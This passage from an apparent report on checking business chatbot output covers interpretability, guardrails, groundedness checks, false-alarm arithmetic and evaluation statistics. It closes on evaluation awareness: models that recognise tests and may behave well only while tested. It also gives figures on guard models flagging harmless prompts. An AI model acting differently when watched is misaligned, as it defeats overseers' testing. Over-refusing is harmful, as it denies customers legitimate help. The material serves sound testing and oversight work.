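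Nanda still wants the research to continue, as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", because internal measurements and output tests can each reveal problems that the other misses. He is not very confident in his forecast, especially since AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. He is writing about deception by systems far more capable than people, but his doubt about complex systems also applies to the retailer and its refund emails. Amodei and Nanda disagree about how far interpretability will go, but neither gives a business a reason to stop checking outputs now.

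### Verifying an answer without explaining it

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a very short time, so they are usually much less concentrated than at their peak. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day. The key was a new auxiliary equation.

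Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from basic assumptions or results it has already checked. Nobody needs to know how the model came up with the auxiliary equation. The model might have combined ideas from old papers or tried thousands of dead ends, and its account of the search might be false. None of this would affect the proof, because Lean checks the steps themselves.

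Lean can establish that a formal statement is true, but people still have to confirm that it means the same as the original problem. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics. Readers had less evidence for the results without a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues".

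Mathematicians can also have plenty left to understand after a proof is verified. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Those groups want to know why the theorem is true and what else the method can do, which is a separate question from how the model found the proof.

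Business prose rarely has such a checker. A program can check some parts of a reply, for example by comparing the return window with the policy or adding up the figures in an invoice. Even then, the retailer needs the equivalent of the right formal statement, such as an up-to-date policy file. A reply could match an outdated file and still be wrong. And no formal rule settles whether a reply answers the customer's real question, leaves out something important or gives a misleading impression.

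Verification also helps less when it takes as long as the original work. A reader can check in a minute whether a cited book exists, but has to read all of a 500-page report to check whether a summary has picked its five most important facts.

### What an explanation would still add

Even if the retailer could easily verify every reply, an explanation would still help it predict failures on inputs that nobody thought to include in its tests. If engineers discovered that the policy stops influencing replies when a customer's message is very long, the retailer could expect trouble with long messages before any arrived, including messages about products it does not yet sell.

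Explanations also help with repair. A check stops one bad reply, but the model will go on producing others like it. A partial explanation of the Russian replies led developers to the training data at fault. Without an explanation, the retailer can reword its prompt until the errors become rarer. This often works, but the retailer cannot tell whether it has removed the cause or only its effect on the test messages.

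Finally, a business may owe reasons to a person affected by its decision, and checking that the decision is correct does not meet this obligation. Suppose the retailer also offers store credit in the United States and turns down an applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, even if its model is complicated. A lender that correctly refused a loan but had a chatbot make up a plausible reason would break the rule. Amodei gives mortgage decisions as a case in which the law keeps opaque models out.

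Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Separate provisions deal with human oversight. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, so a business should confirm which dates now apply to it. An ordinary reply about a refund would probably fall outside both laws.

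It is doubtful whether current explanation methods can meet such duties. Savulescu and colleagues distinguish the reasons that led someone to a decision from reasons that would justify it. They argue that methods applied after a decision are presented as giving the actual reasons but give, at most, a justification. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that these methods often fail to reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision, and that the law should not require explainability unless it can reveal those reasons more reliably.

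Credit applications consist mostly of structured data, so a lender can decide them with a readable scorecard, as Rudin recommends, without waiting for better methods. It can limit the language model to wording the letter. Someone can then check that the letter gives the same reasons as the scorecard.

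## Automated guardrails: how they work and what they miss

A retailer that cannot explain its model's replies can still use guardrails, which are automated checks outside the model that block, correct or flag what goes in or comes out. Some are a single line of code that searches for a forbidden phrase, and others are language models. Guardrails can check all 10,000 replies, which would be too expensive to do with human readers.

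### The boots reply, check by check

An input filter checks the customer's message about the boots before it reaches the model. It looks for messages the system should not handle, such as abuse, attempts to manipulate the model and questions unrelated to the shop. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. It uses an allowlist, which describes the requests the assistant is meant to handle, and a blocklist, which describes those it should reject. An allowlist alone turned away too many customers, because nobody can list every legitimate request. Uber therefore also runs the filter in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions without enforcing them, and adds legitimate requests that were missing from the allowlist. On Uber's own benchmark, the filter's rate of wrong approvals was 4.7%, compared with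 25.0% for a generic language-model filter.

The question about the boots passes. Software then finds the return policy in a set of approved documents and adds it to the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from that text. This makes errors less likely, but the model still drafts the reply that promises 60 days.

Pattern rules check that the draft has the right format and contains no card numbers or banned phrases. A classifier then scores it for threats, hate and other harmful content. The draft passes both checks because it is well formatted and polite. A groundedness check then compares its claims with the policy and finds that the draft gives 60 days where the policy gives 30.

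The system then has to handle the flagged draft. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues built a prototype that answers business emails (*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, 2026). Its guardrail can pass a draft, block it or return it to the model for revision, up to a fixed number of times. A separate program then applies fixed business rules to send the reply, stop it or hold it for a person's approval. If that program cannot reach its rules or records, it blocks the reply. *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends deciding in advance what happens when a guardrail is triggered and reserving human review for the most critical replies. The retailer could return the draft to the model with a note that the policy gives 30 days, and send it to an employee if the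 second attempt also fails.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is ordinary code, like the short program that compares the number of days in a draft with the number in the policy. That program would always catch "within 60 days", but it would miss "within two months" and "you still have plenty of time", and it might wrongly flag "we refund returns within 5 days".

Grynets and colleagues tested their guard, which looked for personal data and forbidden promises, on 29 drafts that they had labelled by hand. Its recall, or detection rate, was 0.688 and its false positive rate was 0.308, which means it caught 11 of 16 bad drafts and blocked 4 of 13 good ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.733.

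Every bad draft the guard missed used a form its patterns did not cover. One had a card number with dots between the digits, and another promised "you will be fully reimbursed", a phrase not on the list. The good drafts it blocked contained harmless numbers in the same format as sensitive ones. It flagged a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as card numbers. A retailer's replies often include such numbers, so these false alarms could be frequent.

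Grynets and colleagues deliberately wrote many of the drafts to slip past the guard, so the rates do not predict how well it would work on ordinary email. But they show why adding patterns is not a complete solution. A looser pattern for card numbers would catch the one with dots but would also wrongly flag more order numbers. The retailer could reduce these errors by checking each long number against its own list of orders.

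### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a list of patterns, so it can recognise a threat even when the wording isn't on any list. It scores the text, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Many of the best-known classifiers, called guard models, are small language models that developers have trained further to label text as safe or unsafe.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared six guard models on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

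F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They also counted how many prompts each guard flagged in two more test sets, PHTest and the hardest part of OR-Bench, which contain only harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Guard model | F1 on English replies | Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard | 82.6 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 83.5 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
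| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 82.2 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 83.7 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.1 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 80.8 | 17.8% | 90.5% |

Five of the six guards have almost the same F1 score, yet the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that they flag ranges from 7.2% to 90.5%. A business that chose by F1 alone could pick a guard that rejects harmless requests from many of its customers. The two Polyglot guards belong to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are designing a chip to run such models, so an independent test of those two would be useful.

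Ordinary customers rarely write prompts like those in OR-Bench, and false positives can be far less common in practice. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a month of real traffic on one of Anthropic's models, in which a newer screening system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries. That system scores all traffic with a check on the model's own activations, which takes very little compute, and sends whatever looks suspicious to a stronger classifier. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also put a check that needs little compute before one that needs more. This saves a great deal of computing, but a bad message that passes the first check never reaches the stronger one.

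Sensitive words cause many of the false positives. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested a guard on legitimate legal and compliance questions, such as whether an act is a crime under a particular article of the law. The guard flagged 85 of 238 questions before any training on such questions and 1 of 238 afterwards. The extra training also made it less accurate on general safety questions, until Chen mixed general examples back into the training data. A standard guard could similarly flag harmless questions from customers of a shop that sells kitchen knives or weedkiller.

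Guard models are also poor at identifying the evidence for their verdicts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on prompts, written reasoning and final replies. Three other language models had labelled each text and marked the words that justified the label. The best guard's verdicts on final replies had an F1 score of 86%, but the evidence it quoted scored only 14% for overlap with the marked words. An employee who receives a flagged reply may therefore have to find the problem without help.

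Determined users can get past these filters, but ordinary errors matter more to the retailer, and most guard models do not check for them. The 60-day reply contains no harmful content, so even a perfect harmful-content classifier would let it through.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that receives a draft, a set of criteria and perhaps some evidence, and returns a verdict. The retailer could ask one whether a reply answers the customer's question, follows the policy and suits the situation. To change these criteria, it would only have to rewrite the prompt. But a judge is a black box too, and details unrelated to the draft's quality can change its verdict.

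Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied one such detail, the account a model often gives of how it reached its answer. Five judges checked restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In each task a customer listed several requirements, and the judge saw the candidate restaurants, short excerpts from reviews, and one recommendation. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the excerpts always included a review that revealed the error. The researchers kept all this the same while they varied the assistant's account, which was either absent, a short summary, a detailed record of each check, or a detailed record that also included a statement that the assistant had verified the requirement the bad recommendation broke. They also varied whether each review named its restaurant. They ran every combination three times and collected 4,551 usable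 judgments.

A confident record of careful checking did not make the judges miss bad recommendations, at least when the evidence was easy to see. They rejected more than 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, nearly always for the right reason. But when the reviews did not name their restaurants, the judges also wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without a record, and 60% of those with a detailed one. The rate rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-next-80b. It rose much less for two Claude models from Anthropic, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

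In about 60% of the wrong rejections in this condition, the judge's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. When the reviews named their restaurants, that reason disappeared and wrong rejections became much rarer. For the three models that were not from Anthropic, however, wrong rejections still became more common as the record became more detailed. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the judge had treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed to meet. Confidence ratings did little to reveal the errors of the worst judge, Qwen3-next-80b, which gave an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

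If the judges checked 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, then by the study's figures adding a detailed record would catch 7 more bad ones but reject 105 more good ones. The record is therefore worth including only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The tasks all concerned restaurants and the errors were easy to find, so the result may not hold where a record helps the judge find a hidden mistake. For short replies with a clear policy, however, the retailer would probably do better to give the judge only the draft, the customer's message and the policy, all clearly labelled, and leave out the model's account of how carefully it checked.

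### How a groundedness check works

For business text, it is usually most useful to check whether a source supports what the reply states. *GSAR* (2026) proposes a variation on the common method, in which a language model splits the reply into small statements, checks each against the source, and reports the share that the source supports. If the source is too long to use whole, the checker can first retrieve the passages most relevant to each statement, as *Deepchecks* (2026) does.

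Suppose the draft about the boots contains four claims:

| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The boots arrived six weeks ago | Customer's message | Supported |
| Sale items are excluded | Return policy | Supported |
| The shop accepts returns within 60 days | Policy gives 30 days | Contradicted |
| The customer can still return the boots | 42 days is more than 30 | Contradicted |

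The score is the number of claims that the evidence supports divided by the total number of claims, which here is 2/4, or 50%. A long reply can score well despite a serious error. A draft with nine supported claims and one false promise scores 90% and would pass a threshold of 80%. The retailer should reject any draft with a contradicted claim, whatever its score. It also needs a policy on claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, because some are harmless, such as "we hope you enjoy your next pair", but others, such as "we will pay for the postage", may not be.

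To do this, the checker can use a general language model or a classifier trained for the purpose. Trained classifiers can mark unsupported words in a few hundredths of a second, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026), but they can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never stated. That paper proposes running a second, open model on the source, the question and the reply, and training a simple classifier on that model's activations. The retailer could use this method even though it cannot see inside the model that wrote the reply.

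Even a perfect groundedness check would miss some errors, because it tests whether the source material supports a reply, not whether the reply is true. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that a reply can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but wrong. If the source were an outdated policy file, for example, the check would approve wrong replies and flag correct ones. It would also fail to catch information that a reply leaves out.

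### How well groundedness checks perform

Tests published in 2026 suggest that checkers find many unsupported claims but also make many mistakes. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,224 answers that three language models had written from supplied documents. People labelled every sentence, and 35% of the answers contained something the document did not support. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, caught 82% of these answers, and 60% of its flags were right. No method they tried reached an F1 score of 0.7.

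Long documents were harder for every method. The judge's F1 score was about 0.72 on documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 on longer ones. A purpose-trained detector's score fell from 0.70 to 0.50. A single human labeller was right only about 77% of the time, so each answer went to several.

Two results in this study should make a buyer cautious about advertised accuracy, because a seller could truthfully report the higher figure in each. The trained detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on an older benchmark whose wrong answers a model had written on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that models had made naturally. One version of the judge scored 0.93 against labels from another language model, but 0.69 against labels from people.

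Newer models still have this problem. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested OpenAI's frontier model Astra and a small verifier called Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with human labels. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. Averaged over the datasets, Jev scored about 73% and Astra about 74%. Both scores varied widely by dataset, with Astra's ranging from 46% to 88%. Some of that variation is chance, because each dataset contributed only 45 claims. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that the two were statistically tied but made different errors, so a business would learn more from reading their mistakes than from comparing the averages.

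Citations, which were so badly wrong in the consulting reports, are no easier to check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) asked eight model judges whether cited sources supported the claims they were cited for. Almost all the links worked, but only 18% of the sources supported their claims, a share the researchers deliberately kept low. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

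An automated checker sometimes fails because its search finds poor evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 claims under three conditions. The model was right 87% of the time with passages that people had selected as relevant, 81% with no evidence, and 38% with passages from a simple word-matching search. The differences were smaller on a set of climate claims, where the corresponding figures were 71%, 69% and 60%. The retailer can avoid this risk by giving the checker its whole policy, which is short. A bank with thousands of pages of terms would have to test its search as carefully as its checker.

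The same check can also give different results on different runs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used a model to compare medical answers with official guidelines. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 errors that reviewers later confirmed, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. The reviewers looked only at answers that some run had flagged, so the true detection rates may be lower. Three runs also cost three times as much as one and can produce more false alarms.

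Some false alarms occur because a detector flags more than the kind of error it was built to find. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a hallucination detector that also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. As a result, only 36% to 57% of the detector's flags were right, depending on the version of the assistant. GPT-5 then reread each flagged answer to separate the real hallucinations from the rest. The retailer might need a similar step for replies such as "I can't tell from your message when the boots arrived", which no policy document will support.

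### Uncertainty signals

When a model guesses an answer, it will often give a different one if asked again. A guardrail can therefore run the same prompt several times and measure how much the answers disagree. This works even when there is no source document to check the answer against. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) includes the method in a toolkit of hallucination detectors, along with model judges and classifiers that use the model's activations.

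One common measure is semantic entropy. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "within 30 days" and "up to a month" count as the same, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If five drafts all give the same return window, H is 0. If three give 60 days and two give 30, H is about 0.97, a clear warning that at least some of them are wrong.

In the example at the start, the model gave "60" a probability of 70.5%. All five drafts would therefore contain "60" about 17% of the time (0.705⁵), and the measure would show no uncertainty. If the probability were 99%, this would happen 95% of the time. The method detects inconsistency, so it will miss errors when a model has thoroughly learned a wrong answer or misreads the policy the same way each time. Drafts can also disagree when nothing is wrong, for example when a question has several good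 answers.

Semantic entropy was the best method tested in *HalluScan* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.688. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a related method that compares an answer with three alternatives. On one dataset it caught 94% of the unsupported answers, but only 21% of its flags were right, because it flagged nearly everything. Generating five drafts for each customer also costs about five times as much as generating one. The retailer might reserve this method for unusual questions that the policy does not cover.

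### Guardrails on work with several steps

Suppose the retailer now lets its model issue refunds as well as write about them. The instruction "Refund £80 to this customer" is correct if a manager approved the refund and wrong otherwise, so a guardrail that checks only the instruction cannot determine whether it is correct.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with 100 pairs of business workflows. Both workflows in a pair end in the same action, but earlier steps make it acceptable in one and a policy violation in the other. A checker that was given only the final action caught 9% of the violations. One that first extracted the relevant facts from the earlier steps, such as who had approved what and where the data was going, caught 96% and accepted 94% of the harmless versions.

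Ordinary guardrails did poorly. A keyword filter and rules that checked individual steps stopped none of these violations, and a model judge stopped about a third. Rules that could read the whole history stopped only 8%, so access to the earlier steps was not enough. The best existing guardrail, which reasoned about the history, still missed 39%.

Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at a real online retailer. Only 8% of its workflows had ended in a visible violation, but they put the remaining risk at 61%, because many of the agent's actions would have broken the rules given the earlier steps. In one typical case, a routine upload to an outside marketing platform would have included internal prices. The audit added about half a second and less than a third of a cent to a typical action, so neither delay nor cost is a good reason to skip it for refunds.

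### Why most alarms can be false

Even a guardrail that catches most errors can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 2% of the retailer's 10,000 replies are wrong, and a guardrail catches 90% of the wrong replies but also flags 5% of the correct ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the guardrail's rates are better than many of the results above.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
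|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct replies | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The guardrail flags 670 replies, but only 180 of them, or 27%, are wrong. The other 490 are correct, but somebody must still read them or the model must rewrite them. The guardrail reduces the error rate from 2% of all replies to about 0.2% of those that pass. The 20 wrong replies it misses go to customers unless something else stops them.

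In general, if p is the share of replies that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If 10% of the replies were wrong, the same guardrail's flags would be right 67% of the time, compared with 3.5% if only 0.2% were wrong. Results from a benchmark with many wrong answers can therefore mislead a business whose model is usually right. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge had a precision of 60% on a set of answers, more than a third of which were faulty. Its figures imply that it flagged about 29% of the good answers. On the retailer's replies, it would catch 164 of the 200 errors but raise about 2,800 false alarms, so only about one flag in 18 would be right.

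When errors are rare, a low false positive rate can therefore matter more than a slightly higher detection rate. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on real scientific peer reviews in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. One detector, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task, found all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound material. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, found 17 and wrongly flagged 0.3%. If those rates held for the retailer, the trained detector would catch all 200 wrong replies but raise about 2,170 false alarms. Claude would miss 30 wrong replies and raise about 30 false alarms. Twenty errors are too few to measure the detection rates precisely, but the difference in false alarms is large.

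Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a missed error does and on what happens to a flagged reply. If the model simply writes a new draft, 2,000 false alarms matter little, though some of the new drafts may introduce new errors. If an employee spends a minute reading each one, the false alarms take up more than 33 hours a month. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) notes that a business has to choose a threshold that fits its review budget. A retailer whose staff can read only 300 flagged replies a month would have to raise the illustrative guardrail's threshold until it flagged fewer than half as many replies as before, and some of the 180 wrong replies it used to catch would then go out.

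## Testing a model whose workings are unknown

To set a guardrail's threshold sensibly, the retailer needs to know how often its model is wrong and how many of those errors the guardrail catches. It can find out by running the model on a fixed set of messages and counting both. Working out how far those counts apply to untested messages is harder.

### Building an evaluation set

Past requests make the best test inputs, because staff who invent test messages tend to write clear ones about familiar problems. The retailer could draw 1,000 customer messages at random from recent months, remove personal details, and store each message with the policy and order records the model would have received.

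Before anyone looks at the drafts, the retailer should write down what counts as an error. A program can check the dates and return windows, but the rest needs judging by a person or by a model whose verdicts people have compared with their own. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft four-stage method for organisations designing such tests themselves, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

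A test's answer key can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. The models were markedly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50.

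A random sample contains few messages of any rare kind, so the retailer may want to add more of the kinds that cause errors. It then has to weight the results by how often customers send each kind. Suppose again that the model gets the return window wrong in 8% of replies to customers who ask "is it too late?" and in 0.1% of all others. If a tenth of customers ask that question, the overall error rate is 0.89%. If half of the messages in the test set contain it, the unweighted error rate would be 4.05%.

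### What a count of errors proves

Suppose the model makes 20 errors on 1,000 randomly chosen messages. The measured error rate p is 2%, and the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of tests. Here that comes to about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. At 10,000 replies a month, that is between about 110 and 290 wrong ones.

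If the model makes no errors at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is absurd. The retailer can ask instead how high the true rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. A model with error rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 tests produce no errors, they rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one reply in 100,000 gives the wrong return window, the retailer would need about 300,000 tests without an error, and someone would have to check 30 months of its replies.

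The retailer can also use these calculations to set a pass mark, which it should do before it sees the results. Suppose it will release the system only if it is confident that fewer than 1% of replies are wrong. With 1,000 test messages it can allow four errors, because a model with a true error rate of 1% would make four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would still fail more than half the time, even though it meets the retailer's standard. To make that less likely, the retailer should use a larger test set rather than relax the rule.

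An overall rate gives a clumsy sentence and a false promise of money the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare but very damaging failure. They suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds before a system moves from a pilot to real use, and stricter ones for systems that act without human approval. The retailer could add a second condition that no test reply may offer money the policy does not allow.

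### Requests and wordings that the test set lacks

All of this arithmetic holds only if next month's messages come from the same source as the test messages. Even then, a random sample can miss rare kinds of message. If one message in 1,000 is of a particular kind, a random set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), although about ten customers a month will send one. Old messages also won't include questions about later events, such as a new product recall.

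A model can also make errors when a familiar question is put in unfamiliar words. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on prompts altered in ways that should not affect the answer.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
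|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a price is within a range | Different currency format | 96% | 91% |
| Decide whether a price is within a range | Typos | 96% | 80% |
| Work out which of two people received something | Names in another language | 98% | 83% |
| Work out which of two people received something | Reworded sentence | 98% | 71% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Irrelevant text added | 65% | 55% |

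They deliberately chose changes that lowered accuracy, so a typical typo does less damage than these did. But *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs contain typing errors or faulty grammar.

Larger and newer models have the same weakness. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers of a competition on mathematical reasoning, gives examples from olympiad problems. GPT-5.2 solved one problem in every attempt, but in only 60% of attempts after a rewording that kept the meaning. Typos cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another from 60% to 30%. These are selected cases, and olympiad problems are much harder than refund emails. Rabanser and colleagues tried five paraphrases of every task on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Sensitivity to wording varied greatly between models, and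 the latest ones were generally only modestly better. Oddly, most of the models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out.

The retailer can test for this with little effort. It takes 100 messages from its set, makes several versions of each with typos, slang or sentences in a different order, and checks whether the replies still give the same return window.

### Different answers to the same message

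The random choice of tokens makes replies vary from run to run. A business can often remove most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software choose the most likely token every time. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed and still got varying results. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the provider's computers are, can change which token the software chooses when two are almost equally likely.

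They ran every task five times and scored consistency as

C = average of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeded at a given task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. The most common violation of the rules in the customer service tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

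Running each message several times is therefore worthwhile, but it does not replace testing more messages. Suppose the retailer tests 100 messages ten times each and finds 20 errors in 1,000 replies. If all 20 come from two messages that fail every time, it has seen two failures in 100 messages, and the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. NIST's *New Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error and is usually the one a business cares about.

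The pattern of errors also matters. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more likely to give different answers to the same question when it was about fallacies. Their answers about tables were steadier, but some of those questions were much harder than others. If the retailer's errors are also concentrated in difficult messages, it can find those messages and send them to an employee, which it cannot do if the errors occur at random.

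### Retesting after every change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, policy file and software that was tested. The retailer controls most of these, but the provider can replace the model, and the new version may be worse at the retailer's task even if it is better on average.

An experiment with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 shows how that can happen. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises and told them to answer with one word, yes or no. The 4-billion-parameter version was right 93.2% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 84.8%. The larger model scored lower because 113 of its 1,200 replies used neither word. When the researchers restricted it to the two permitted answers, it scored 94.3%. Business software that relied on a "yes" or "no" would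 therefore have worked less well after an upgrade to the larger model.

Rabanser and colleagues compared different models rather than successive updates of one, and also found that newer models were not always more reliable. On one of their two benchmarks, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. The researchers recommend repeating tests over time, because reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

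Testers usually rerun the whole test set after any change, even a small edit to the prompt, and compare the results message by message. Suppose the old version made 20 errors and the new one makes 14, because it fixes 12 of the old errors but adds 6 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Someone should still read the 6 new errors, since they may have a common cause.

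A test set also becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between versions. If the retailer tries 20 prompts that all have a true error rate of 2% and keeps the one that scores best on its 1,000 messages, that prompt will probably show an error rate of about 1.2%, purely by luck. The remedy is to set some messages aside and use them only to test the final choice.

### Conformal prediction

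The methods so far estimate an error rate. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to limit how often errors reach customers, by withholding the drafts that look least trustworthy. It needs a score for each draft, such as the result of a groundedness check or the agreement among several drafts.

The retailer takes n drafts that people have marked as right or wrong and that nobody used to develop the score. It chooses a limit α, the share of messages for which it is willing to send a wrong reply. It then finds the lowest threshold for which

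(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of wrong drafts that score at or above the threshold. With 1,000 drafts and a limit of 0.5%, k can be at most 4. If 20 of the drafts are wrong, the threshold has to stop 16 of them. From then on, the system sends every new draft that reaches the threshold and withholds the rest for an employee.

The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 0.5% of new messages will get a wrong reply. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, and it holds even if the score is poor. This is because a new message from the same source as the 1,000 old ones is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. The "+ 1" allows for the new draft being wrong and passing, and even then only 5 of the 1,001 drafts would be wrong and go out.

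A poor score meets the limit by withholding many drafts. The 0.5% is a share of all messages, so if the threshold holds back 70% of drafts, up to 1.7% of the replies the retailer sends could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of message, so it can hold even if customers who ask "is it too late?" receive far more wrong replies than others. Some versions of the method score each claim separately and delete the doubtful ones, which keeps more of the text but can omit what the customer needed.

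The calculation is valid only if new cases resemble the old ones. A new returns policy, a holiday rush or an updated model can break this assumption without any sign in the calculation. Scores can also become less useful when inputs change. In the price task, Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of the model's output tokens to measure confidence. The AUROC of this measure fell from 0.79 on familiar prompts to 0.63 when the currency format changed. After any such change, the retailer needs newly labelled drafts and a new threshold.

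### When a model recognises a test

A model may also be able to tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common and has made testing before release less reliable, because a model could behave well only during tests.

A model does not always say when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for unspoken signs of this suspicion, using the tool that turns Claude's activations into sentences. The signs appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would do something destructive, such as deleting important files, while writing code. They appeared in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

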